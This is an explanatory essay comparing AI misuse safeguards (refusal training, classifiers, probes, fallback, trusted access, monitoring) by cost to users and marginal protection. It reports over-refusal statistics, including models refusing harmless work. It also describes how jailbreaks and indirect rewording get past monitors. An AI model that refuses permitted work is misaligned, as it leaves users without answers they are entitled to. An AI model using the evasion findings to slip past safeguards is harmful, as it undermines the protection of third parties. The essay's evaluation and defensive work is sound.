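# Choosing among AI safeguards: cost to users, effectiveness and harm to third parties

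## What safeguards can a developer choose among, and whom do they affect?

An AI safeguard is any measure a developer takes to stop people from misusing a model. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. Developers of the leading language models run several safeguards at once because none stops every attempt at misuse. Each safeguard also burdens people who mean no harm, so a developer has to choose among them rather than apply them all at full strength.

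Much of the difficulty comes from dual-use requests, which serve good and bad ends equally well. For example, a user might paste in the code behind a server's login page and ask whether it has a flaw that would let someone in without a password. The same message, word for word, could come from the server's maintainer, who wants to fix any flaw, or from someone who copied the code from a product that hospitals run and wants their patient records.

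Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories in its account of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. The categories are prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The login-page question is low-risk dual use if other available models could also find the flaw, and high-risk if they would miss it. This makes the request hard to classify in advance, because nobody can tell which kind of flaw the code contains until something has found it.

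### One request, seven safeguards

The oldest approach is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. The model itself decides whether to refuse as it writes a reply, based on the conversation so far, and the user sees an ordinary message declining to help. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page about its model GPT-5.3-Codex, gives stealing credentials as an example of what the company trains the model to refuse. The login-page question is far less clear, and the text alone gives no reason to treat its two senders differently. OpenAI has since started using some information from outside the text. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, the company can shift the refusal boundary for users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so that the same words get a more cautious reply.

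A classifier is a separate, usually smaller, system that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful. An input classifier scores the request before the model writes anything. It may also check material the user never typed. On Fable 5, this includes files, stored memory and web search results, and such content can trigger a block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. When a classifier blocks a request sent through the API, the interface for sending requests from other software, the programmer receives an empty answer marked as a refusal, with a category such as "cyber", as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains. The marker is the same when the model itself declines, and according to Anthropic's billing guide, the category identifies a classifier's block.

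Output filtering uses a classifier to score the answer while the model is still writing it, and stops or withholds the answer based on that score. The user may see text appear and then break off. This is a real gain for the login page, because the danger lies in what the model finds, and the classifier can now score the answer itself, whether that is a vague paragraph about checking passwords properly or an exact account of a serious security hole. But an answer can look innocent without the question that prompted it, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) replaced Anthropic's older pair of classifiers, one for requests and one for answers, with an "exchange classifier". It scores the request first, then rescores the growing answer together with the request, a batch of tokens (word fragments) at a time. Hired testers found fewer serious ways past it, and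 it cost about 50% more to run.

Probes need less computation than classifiers that read text. A probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to catch cyberattack requests. The researchers chose this field partly because its harmful prompts closely resemble common defensive work. The simplest probe multiplies the activations at each token by learned weights, averages the results over the whole request and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

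A probe that averages scores across a whole input can miss the one line that matters in ten thousand lines of code. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that an averaging probe did worse than the smallest stand-alone classifier they tried. One of the designs from Kramár and colleagues therefore uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average. Kramár and colleagues also used the probe as a first stage that decides requests with very high or very low scores and leaves the uncertain ones, which can be under a tenth of the total, to a full language model. Users notice only what the developer does in response to a high score.

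Instead of refusing a flagged request, a developer can use fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model. On Fable 5, flagged cybersecurity requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and a chat user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. If the user turns switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5.3-Codex, routing its high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2. Fallback depends entirely on the classifier that triggers it and so repeats all of its mistakes, but it changes their consequences. Both people asking about the login page get an answer from a model that will find the easy flaws and probably miss the hard ones.

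Trusted access means looser safeguards for users whose identity or profession the developer has verified. It acts before the user sends anything, and it draws on the fact that every other safeguard has to guess at: Anthropic itself writes of high-risk dual-use work that what separates the legitimate case from the harmful one is who is doing it and under what authorization. The user sees an application or an identity check, and afterwards fewer interruptions. In its strongest form the two groups get what look like different products. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which the company released only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. (Such programmes can also leave out people who deserved to be let in, with consequences beyond the applicants themselves.)

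Monitoring comes last, after the model has answered. It can detect patterns across many conversations that a single question wouldn't reveal, such as someone asking the same question about the login pages of thirty different hospitals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists offline detection as a layer alongside trained refusals and classifiers. The user notices nothing until the developer restricts or closes the account. The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, which summarizes an OpenAI statement, also mentions banning the same person's other accounts and trying to stop new ones. An attacker still keeps any answers received before a ban.

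### When the weights are public

Most of the safeguards above work only if the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Some developers instead publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run a copy. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a person with the weights can trivially disable any external filter, that nobody can monitor use centrally or check who the users are, and that a release cannot be undone because existing copies keep working.

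A model keeps its refusal training when its weights are released, but further training can undo it. Researchers have tried to build models that resist such tampering, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), others have reversed these techniques with fewer than 100 training examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove refusals from an open model, so refusals may still stop casual attackers, though determined attackers are the greater concern.

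*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models share the weakness, since many companies let customers pay to fine-tune (further train) a model they never download, and researchers had already removed the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way. This is true, but a company that hosts the altered model can still run a classifier around it and can withdraw the service.

Keeping dangerous material out of a model's training is a safeguard that is harder to remove. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the text on which a model first trains in *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues count this among the successes for knowledge related to biological weapons, but note that the filter also removed many harmless documents. They treat the question as open for hacking, because the harmful and useful capabilities are so closely intertwined. For example, a model that never learned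 how logins fail can't help an engineer fix them.

### Errors and the threshold

A classifier or a probe produces a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the safeguard acts. This is the detection threshold. With a score $s$ and a threshold $\tau$, the safeguard flags the request when $s > \tau$. Four outcomes are then possible. Suppose that 10,000 people send variously worded questions about software flaws and that 100 of them are attackers (the numbers are invented):

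| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 198 false positives | 9,702 true negatives | 9,900 |

The true positive rate is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and the false negative rate is the other 10%. The false positive rate is 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Even so, 198 of the 288 flagged requests, more than two thirds, came from people who had done nothing wrong. This happens whenever attackers are rare, which is usually the case.

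Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that go unanswered, whichever safeguard is responsible. If the developer blocks all 198 wrongly flagged requests and the model declines another 99 harmless requests because of its training, over-refusal is 297 out of 9,900, or 3%. If the developer instead sends the 198 to a weaker model that answers every one, over-refusal drops to 1%, while the false positive rate stays at 2%.

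Lowering the threshold catches more attackers but also flags more engineers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues based their exchange classifier's threshold on the burden on users, setting it to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the two error rates, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. With Fable 5, Anthropic accepted more false alarms and deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on requests it knew were likely benign. It calls these blocked but probably innocent requests a safety margin, and made that margin much larger than in any earlier launch. A developer can't determine the right weighting from statistics. A better classifier softens the trade-off because it separates attackers from engineers more cleanly at any threshold, but it gives the same score to the two people who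 send the same message about the same login page, so any threshold stops both or neither.

Published error rates also need careful reading because developers may define a false positive differently from the table in this section. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) counts a false positive when a classifier fires on content outside the scope the company has set for it. Virology is inside that scope, so when the classifier flags a vaccine researcher's question and a weaker model answers it, the paper counts the flag as correct, even though the table would count it as a false positive because the request was harmless.

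### Four parties

Legitimate users, like the engineer, want a good answer without delay or suspicion. Misusers want the same answer, but safeguards are meant to frustrate them, so their losses do not count towards user cost. User cost is everything legitimate users lose because of a safeguard: answers, quality, time, money, privacy and knowledge of what was done.

Third parties are people affected by a model's use who are neither its users nor its developer. Here they are the patients whose records are behind the login page. They never agreed to anything and have no say in which safeguards run. Answering the attacker harms them, but not answering the engineer may harm them too, so a stricter safeguard isn't necessarily better for them.

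The developer pays for the computing, loses customers when it refuses too many requests and takes the blame when it refuses too few. It also has its own commercial interests. For example, Fable 5's classifiers block requests for help with developing competing AI models, which Anthropic restricts under its commercial terms. Customers see these refusals in the same form as refusals meant to prevent cyberattacks.

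Anderljung and Hazell describe the basic conflict as a trade-off between misuse and use, in which a restriction may reduce use more than misuse. Comparing two safeguards is easy when one burdens users far more than the other and protects no better. It is harder when a developer could either train its model to refuse more or put a classifier on the output, and expects both to leave about as many engineers without an answer. How should a developer choose between two safeguards that burden users about equally?

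## What does a safeguard cost the people who use the model?

Two safeguards can leave the same number of engineers without an answer but affect them very differently. One might cut off a reply halfway through an afternoon's work and charge for the half that arrived, while the other passes the question to a weaker model within seconds. Any comparison has to start by separating the kinds of loss a user can face, only some of which have a good measure.

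### Six kinds of cost

Refusals are the easiest to count, since measuring over-refusal takes only a set of harmless requests. But testers calculate their rates with different denominators. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, repeated Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 falls back to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions, but recorded fallback in about 8% of tasks in its own tests. For the later Fable 5.1, it reported that about 4% of output tokens came from a fallback model. A session can contain dozens of requests, and a request can use thousands of tokens, so these figures can't be converted into one another, and the drop from 8% to 4% doesn't show that the safeguards became looser.

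A tester can measure how much a safeguard worsens answers by scoring the model on the same questions with and without it and comparing the scores. This misses the effect on later answers when a safeguard switches the conversation to a weaker model. When this happens with Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. One flagged message can therefore lower the quality of twenty later answers that no classifier flagged.

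Delay and price can be measured in seconds, tokens and money, but the bill depends on the developer's rules. On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges nothing for a cybersecurity request that a classifier blocks before any output appears. It does charge for one blocked by the biology classifier, and says that charging helps to disrupt coordinated attacks. If the block comes partway through an answer, the user pays for the part already written, which can be long. *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, a blog post by the biology software company LatchBio, found that on several of its tests most refusals came after the model had started analysing the data. In the median run of this kind, the model had produced about 1,900 tokens and executed four commands before the block.

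No standard test measures how much identity checks burden users, but a developer could report the hours applicants spend, the days they wait and the share of honest applicants it turns away. The burden can also continue after approval. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's verification programme for security professionals did not yet cover Opus 5.5, so a verified tester had to choose between the newer model with full safeguards and an older one with looser safeguards.

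There is also no agreed way to measure how users are affected when they aren't told that a safeguard acted. Chat users see a notice when Claude switches models, but in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the switch appeared in a separate log entry and not in the answer, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. Professional testers had to search the logs to learn which model they had scored. A programmer who doesn't check them will blame Fable 5 for a mistake an older model made. She also can't report a false positive she never noticed, so hidden interventions make the count of refused answers too low.

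Retained data, the sixth kind, is the hardest to quantify because most users notice no loss, but a few can no longer use the model.

### Eleven safeguards on six small models

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured three of these costs side by side. The paper tested 11 published safeguards that anyone can add to an existing model, using six models with public weights. It measured protection with the unsafe questions in XSTest, a collection of harmless and harmful questions that use the same alarming vocabulary.

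They measured cost by over-refusal, task performance and computation. They tested over-refusal with XSTest's harmless questions and ordinary queries from Open Assistant, a public set of chatbot conversations. They tested performance with questions in mathematics, health and law and a test of following instructions, and they measured computation in tokens, time and energy. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted the replies into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, and the researchers checked 200 of its labels by hand. Under one safeguard, the model responded to a harmless question about why black beans should never be president by saying it couldn't give guidance on racial discrimination.

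The results for one model, Mistral-7B, show how differently the costs can fall (refusals here are full refusals):

| Safeguard | Unsafe questions answered | Harmless XSTest questions refused | Ordinary queries refused | Maths problems correct (GSM8K) | Health questions correct | Output tokens per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 55% | 42% | 436 |
| PPL | 27.5% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 55% | 42% | 480 |
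| Retokenization | 25.5% | 12.9% | 29.0% | 32% | 13% | 323 |
| PriorityGoal | 10.6% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 48% | 16% | 340 |
| Self-Defend | 1.0% | 80.8% | 67.7% | 1% | 10% | 468 |
| SmoothLLM | 27.5% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 44% | 41% | 2,627 |

Self-Defend, which makes the model examine a request before answering it, protected best by a wide margin, but it did so by refusing most requests, including four in five harmless XSTest questions and two thirds of ordinary queries. On Llama 3.1 it was far less disruptive for users. It cut unsafe answers from 7.5% to 1.5%, raised full refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 4.8% to 17.2% and left accuracy on the maths problems at 81%, although accuracy on health questions fell from 53% to 14%. Because the effect on users varies so much between models, a developer needs results for the specific model.

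SmoothLLM runs several altered copies of each request through the model and combines the results. On both Mistral and Llama, this took about six times as many output tokens and six times as long as running the model alone. It reduced the share of unsafe questions answered by only half a percentage point on each model, roughly one question. This isn't quite a fair test, because SmoothLLM was built to resist attacks that disguise a request with odd strings of text, and the XSTest questions aren't disguised. Zhang and colleagues say that it works well against such attacks, but their own results don't show this.

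PPL, which rejects text that a language model finds statistically improbable, did not lower exam scores, but it fully refused between 42% and 45% of ordinary queries on each of the six models. On Mistral, it improved protection by only half a point. These results make it hard to accept the advice of Zhang and colleagues, who call simple rules like PPL "often the safest default" for general-purpose assistants because they don't lower exam scores. PriorityGoal, which instructs the model to put safety before helpfulness, refused none of the ordinary queries on Mistral, but accuracy on health questions dropped from 42% to 16%. A tester who measured only refusals or only exam accuracy would have missed the harm done by one of these safeguards.

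The models in this study date from 2024, are small by current standards and lag far behind those most people now use. Zhang and colleagues also left out newer kinds of safeguard and did not test the safeguards on leading closed models such as Claude or Gemini. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to a system like Fable 5. The need to measure several costs at once probably does apply, because a safeguard can cause refusals, worse answers or delays regardless of the model's size, and each of these shows up on a different test.

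### Who pays for Fable 5's safeguards

The best evidence of how safeguards affect users of a leading model comes from the independent tests that followed Fable 5's release on 9 June 2026. Anthropic had set the model's classifiers to flag a broad range of requests so that it could release the model sooner, and the testers' requests triggered them.

The 8% fallback rate in Artificial Analysis's tests is an average over ten benchmarks. The rate was only 2% on GDPval-AA, which consists of real-world work tasks, and 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Most fallbacks across the whole index came from science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, saw a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

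Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives the model two scores, one with Claude Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable 5 refused and one with every refusal counted as a failure. On the company's overall index, the two scores were nearly the same, at 75.14% and 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from 2nd place to 94th. The margin of error for the higher score is 1.94 points, so chance can't explain the drop. A refusal lowers the score only if Opus 4.8 had answered that question correctly, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37% of the questions.

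Both GPQA scores reflect service that real users received. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged question went to Opus 4.8 automatically, so a chemistry student using the chat window got roughly the service that the 93% score measures. A company using the API got no answer to a flagged question unless its programmers had set up the fallback. Without it, the company got roughly the service that the 56% score measures. The gap between the scores shows how much fallback helps users compared with refusal. The gap was smaller in a test of Fable 5.1 on computer tasks, where Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that counting fallback-assisted tasks as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%. Fallback was used on 23 of the 267 tasks, and the scores imply that the weaker models solved 16 of them.

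The results are worse for long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests work over many steps, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, sometimes switching models partway through. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with a pass rate of 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The two groups contain different tasks, so some of that gap may come from difficulty rather than the switch.

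Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation, reported that Fable 5 fell back on the first message of essentially every session on his account, even when the message was "Hello", according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. This is one user's bug report, but it is at least plausible, because the classifiers also read files and stored memory, and a disease modeller's would contain many references to disease.

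In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Ordinary users benefited most, since questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly got through. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, so working virologists were about as restricted as they had been in June. Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

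A safeguard can also burden people outside the field it targets. When Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with a new cybersecurity classifier after withdrawing the model, it acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This affects programmers in general, most of whom never work on security.

### Thirty days of retained data

Anthropic released Fable 5 with a rule that it would keep every prompt and answer for 30 days. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company uses the stored data for monitoring, since some attacks only show up across many requests. According to the same page, no employee can read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers may look at flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. The page also says that Anthropic deletes the data after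 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

The rule affected organisations with a zero-data-retention agreement, under which Anthropic keeps none of their data. At launch, Anthropic's *Covered Models* ruled out such agreements wherever Fable 5 was available. The rule changed nothing for people on ordinary consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

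ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, was one of those affected. Its tests only work if the model has never seen the questions. To test a commercial model, the foundation has to send unpublished questions to the company's servers, so it requires a zero-retention agreement from every provider, according to *ARC Prize Verified*. Anthropic limits who may read the data, but this doesn't meet the condition because a copy still exists. If the questions leaked into training data, they would be worthless for testing every later model too. The foundation therefore declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 in June and said it would run them once it could do so without handing over the questions.

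Businesses had similar trouble, especially in regulated industries. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that a company must notify all its customers and update contracts when it adds another firm to those holding its data. Some information, such as privileged legal material, is subject to strict rules about who may see it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an alternative in which customers store the data in their own cloud accounts and their own staff review whatever the automated monitoring flags. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers pay their cloud providers for storing and moving the data. Anthropic also offered eligible customers zero retention for a limited time while it rolled the system out. ARC Prize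 Foundation's refusal to test Fable 5 did not last. By November 2026, its *Results* listed the model's scores on two of its three tests.

The new arrangement replaces part of the loss of privacy with a financial cost, which can be measured. If a bank chooses to pay for storage, keeping the data in its own hands is worth at least that much to it. But storage bills don't measure the loss to an organisation that looked at the retention rule in June and went to a competitor.

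### The same average, spread or concentrated

Suppose that 100,000 people each send a model 100 harmless requests a month, ten million in all (the numbers are invented). The developer can install either of two classifiers, and each would refuse 0.1% of these requests, or 10,000 a month. Anthropic's researchers chose the same 0.1% rate for their exchange classifier.

A noisy classifier makes its mistakes at random. The chance that a given user meets any refusal during the month is

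$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%,$$

and the chance of meeting two or more is under half a percent. Nine users in ten never find out that the classifier exists, and most of the others rephrase one question and carry on.

A virology classifier refuses only questions about viruses. If 200 of the 100,000 users are virologists, all 10,000 refusals land on them, 50 each, which is half of everything they ask. More generally, when one group sends a share $g$ of the harmless requests and receives all the refusals, and the overall refusal rate is $r$, the group's own rate is

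$$\frac{r}{g} = \frac{0.1\%}{0.2\%} = 50\%.$$

With 100 virologists instead of 200, the classifier could refuse every request they made and the overall rate would still be 0.1%.

Whether the virology classifier is worse depends on how losses add up. If each refusal adds the same loss however many came before it, the two classifiers are equally bad for users. This seems wrong for tools people rely on at work, because a researcher who has half her requests refused can't plan a project around the model, and rephrasing won't help when the subject itself triggers the refusal. But she can move to another model, which limits her loss to the difference between the two. That difference may be small if she is checking a definition, but large if she is designing a vaccine.

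Her departure also distorts the statistics. Once all 200 virologists have given up on the model, nobody asks it about viruses, and the measured refusal rate falls from 0.1% to zero. This looks like an improvement on the developer's dashboard, even though the safeguard has driven out an entire profession.

When refusals are concentrated in a small group, the developer at least knows whom to help. It could verify 200 virologists and exempt them, replacing most of their refusals with an identity check. It couldn't do this for the users the noisy classifier wrongly refuses, because they are refused by chance and have nothing else in common.

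### When two costs count as similar

On Mistral, Retokenization, which breaks words into unusual pieces before the model reads them, and PPL let through nearly the same share of unsafe questions. Retokenization refused 12.9% of the harmless XSTest questions, and PPL refused 11.6%. With a couple of hundred questions in the test, sampling error alone can shift the difference between two such rates by about six points either way, so a gap of 1.3 points is too small to show a real difference. On these figures alone, the two safeguards seem to burden users about equally.

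Retokenization and PPL have different costs for users. People sending ordinary queries would have lost 29% of their answers under retokenization and 43% under PPL, a gap far larger than the measurement error. Retokenization also cut accuracy on maths problems from 55% to 32%, while PPL did not change it. Two safeguards can be called similar in cost only if the comparison covers the same kinds of cost and the same people, and a developer should call the costs different only when the gap exceeds the measurement error.

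A test that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. A classifier that refuses 0.1% of harmless requests will probably refuse none in a sample of 250, and so will one that refuses 0.2%. To have an 80% chance of telling those two apart, a tester needs roughly 23,000 harmless requests for each. The developer therefore has to decide in advance how big a gap would matter and then test enough requests to detect it. Differences are easier to detect when refusals are concentrated in one group, because the rates within that group are high. With requests from virologists, for example, about 400 per classifier are enough to distinguish a 40% refusal rate from a 50% one.

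## How much protection does each safeguard add to the others?

A developer choosing between two safeguards that burden users equally would naturally prefer the one that detects more harmful requests. That works for a model with no other protection. But almost every released model has refusal training, and a classifier that blocks a request the model would have declined anyway prevents no harm. The better measure is marginal protection, the harm a safeguard prevents that the other safeguards in place would have let through. If all harmful requests count equally, a classifier added to a model with refusal training has

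$$\text{marginal protection} = \Pr(\text{model answers}) \times \Pr(\text{classifier blocks} \mid \text{model answers}),$$

where both probabilities refer to harmful requests. The detection rate, $\Pr(\text{classifier blocks})$, ignores whether the model would have answered.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, give enough counts to work out both numbers. They put Jev, a model that returns a probability of harm, in front of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small language model, and sent in 720 harmful prompts. Jev blocked 698 of them, a detection rate of 97%. The language model answered 527 of the prompts when it ran alone and 17 with Jev in front, so Jev stopped 510 answers, or 71% of the total. Its other 188 blocks fell on prompts that the model declined by itself. (These counts are a little generous to Jev. When one of the researchers read 40 of the answers the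 unprotected model gave, six were harmless.)

Another test used a more elaborate arrangement, in which Jev blocked prompts with high scores and let through those with low scores. For prompts in between, the model wrote an answer and Jev then scored it. With everything else fixed, this review of answers cut the number of harmful prompts answered from 47 to 40 and raised the number of harmless prompts refused from 4 to 10 out of 250. If one request in a hundred is harmful, the review would stop about one harmful answer and withhold about 240 harmless ones in every 10,000 requests. It would withhold fewer harmless answers in real traffic, because the harmless prompts in the test came from XSTest and so contain alarming vocabulary. Even so, one could not have predicted such a small gain from Jev's 97% detection rate.

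### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's researchers found a much larger gain in January 2025 (Sharma, Tong et al., *Constitutional Classifiers*). They put one classifier on requests and another on answers, and trained both on examples that a language model had written from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They then tested the system on jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) that sought information about chemical weapons and that the classifiers had not seen in training.

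With refusal training alone, 86% of the jailbreaks succeeded. With the classifiers added, 4.4% did, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The classifiers therefore stopped

$$\frac{86 - 4.4}{86} \approx 95\%$$

of the attacks that the model would have answered, which is a marginal measure and not just a detection rate. The price was 23.7% more computation and a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on the company's ordinary chat traffic. (That figure is the increase, not the total refusal rate, and Constitutional Classifiers++ later lowered both costs.)

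In the most demanding tests, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every question in a field. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later version, so these attacks did not test the system with the low burden on users. The 4.4% comes from automated tests. Anthropic has since reported that participants in a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

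The test set also made a large result more likely because it used jailbreaks, which people write to defeat refusals. The model refused only 14% of them, so most were left for the classifiers to block. When people ask for harmful things without trying to get around refusals, the model refuses more often and a classifier adds less protection.

### Seven monitors and 647 requests

Karne (2026) studies that second situation in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and had a language model reword each one at three levels of explicitness, which he calls indirect, direct and blunt. Two human annotators checked 100 of these sets. One judged that the three versions were the same request in 97% of the sets, and the other judged that they were in all of them.

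Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. He then ran seven monitors on the same requests. Four are classifiers that read the text of the request, two are probes on Gemma's activations, and the last, Latent Guard, compares those activations with the typical activations for harmful and harmless prompts. He set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless chatbot messages.

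The last column of the table covers the 344 requests that the model refused in blunt wording but answered in a softer one.

| Monitor | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Indirect, model refuses: flagged | Indirect, model answers: flagged | Ratio | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
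| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |
| Linear probe | 94% | 43% | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 99% | 45% | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 87% | 44% | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 261 |

Every monitor caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. Llama Guard 3 detected 94% of blunt requests, but the model answered only 12 of them. Llama Guard 3 caught half of those 12, so only about six of its roughly 600 catches prevented anything. Its marginal protection on blunt requests was under 1%.

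The usual measure, testing on blunt requests, also gives a misleading ranking of the monitors. It puts gpt-oss-safeguard last, but that monitor missed the fewest of the 344 requests in the last column.

Karne had two automated graders judge each answer against the original request, and both rated at least one answer harmful for 297 of the 344. The human annotators rated nearly all of the answers they saw as harmful. These ratings suggest that most of the indirect requests were not simply milder ones that the model was right to answer. When Karne separated the requests into eight categories of harm, the combined ratio for the text classifiers was above 1 in each. The pattern is therefore probably not just a result of the model answering less serious kinds of request while the monitors flag more serious ones, and wording probably has an effect of its own.

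The evidence is weaker for gpt-oss-safeguard, because its ratio was only 1.1 (95% interval 1.0 to 1.3) and its verdict changed between runs on roughly a fifth of requests. With a second model, Qwen3-32B, its ratio on indirect requests was 1.0. Some monitors may therefore overlap very little with the model's refusals, at least on indirect requests.

A looser threshold helps. When Karne let WildGuard flag 10% of harmless messages instead of 1%, the number of requests it missed fell from 177 to 39. But no public chatbot could refuse a tenth of its harmless traffic. At 0.1%, the rate Anthropic's researchers chose for their exchange classifier, each of the seven monitors missed between 298 and all 344 of the requests. These results don't show how that classifier would have done, because it also reads the answer and none of Karne's monitors did.

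### Blunt wording as a sign of harm

Karne attributes the overlap to the safeguards' shared sensitivity to wording. As a request's wording gets softer, the model's activations look less like those it produces for harmful requests, and the model becomes more likely to answer. Softer wording also lowers the monitors' harm scores.

Karne tested this explanation by altering Qwen3Guard's activations. He calculated the average difference between its activations for blunt and indirect versions of a request, then added that difference while it processed an indirect request, without changing the text. The share of answered requests it flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A random change of the same size had no effect. When he calculated the difference from blunt and indirect versions of harmless requests instead, the share still rose to 96%, so much of the effect came from bluntness and had little to do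 with harm. This was one intervention on one classifier, and Karne treats the result as consistent with his explanation, not as proof.

Output classifiers may share a weakness with the models they guard. According to *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026), developers often train these classifiers on answers from models with refusal training, and the classifiers learn to treat refusal phrasing as a sign that an answer is safe.

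If wording is the problem, a developer could train a classifier to ignore it. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197, resetting the threshold each time so that it still flagged 1% of ordinary messages. Before retraining, it caught 24% of the indirect requests that the model answers. Training on the original wordings raised this to 42%, and training on all three wordings raised it to 98%.

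But the retrained classifier now flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording, up from under 1%. Its training data had included indirect wording only in harmful examples. Adding harmless requests at all three levels to that data lowered that share to about 1% and left the catch rate at 89%.

The retraining also raised false flags on XSTest's harmless questions from 0.4% to 9.4%, or from one question in 250 to about 24. Training on more harmless requests with alarming words, plus a penalty for changing scores on harmless text, cut this to 4.8%, but it also meant catching fewer harmful requests that use persuasion. Karne held the false positive rate on ordinary messages near 1% throughout. So the retraining gave much better protection with about the same average rate of false flags, but shifted those flags toward people whose harmless work involves alarming vocabulary, such as security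 engineers.

### When two safeguards fail together

Suppose a model answers a share $p_1$ of harmful requests and a filter misses a share $p_2$. A request gets through only if both happen. As Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set out, the share that gets through is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two failures and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are their standard deviations. The correlation is zero if a failure by the model tells you nothing about whether the filter will fail too, and positive if they tend to fail on the same requests. The formula is exact for any two yes-or-no events. The chance that both happen is the product of their chances plus their covariance, and the covariance is $\rho$ times the two standard deviations.

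If a model answers 20% of harmful requests and a filter misses 10%, then 2% of harmful requests get past both when their failures are uncorrelated ($\rho = 0$). The standard deviations of the failures are $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.4$ and $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.3$, and their product is 0.12. With a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, the share that gets past both is $0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.12 = 0.08$, or 8%, four times as many.

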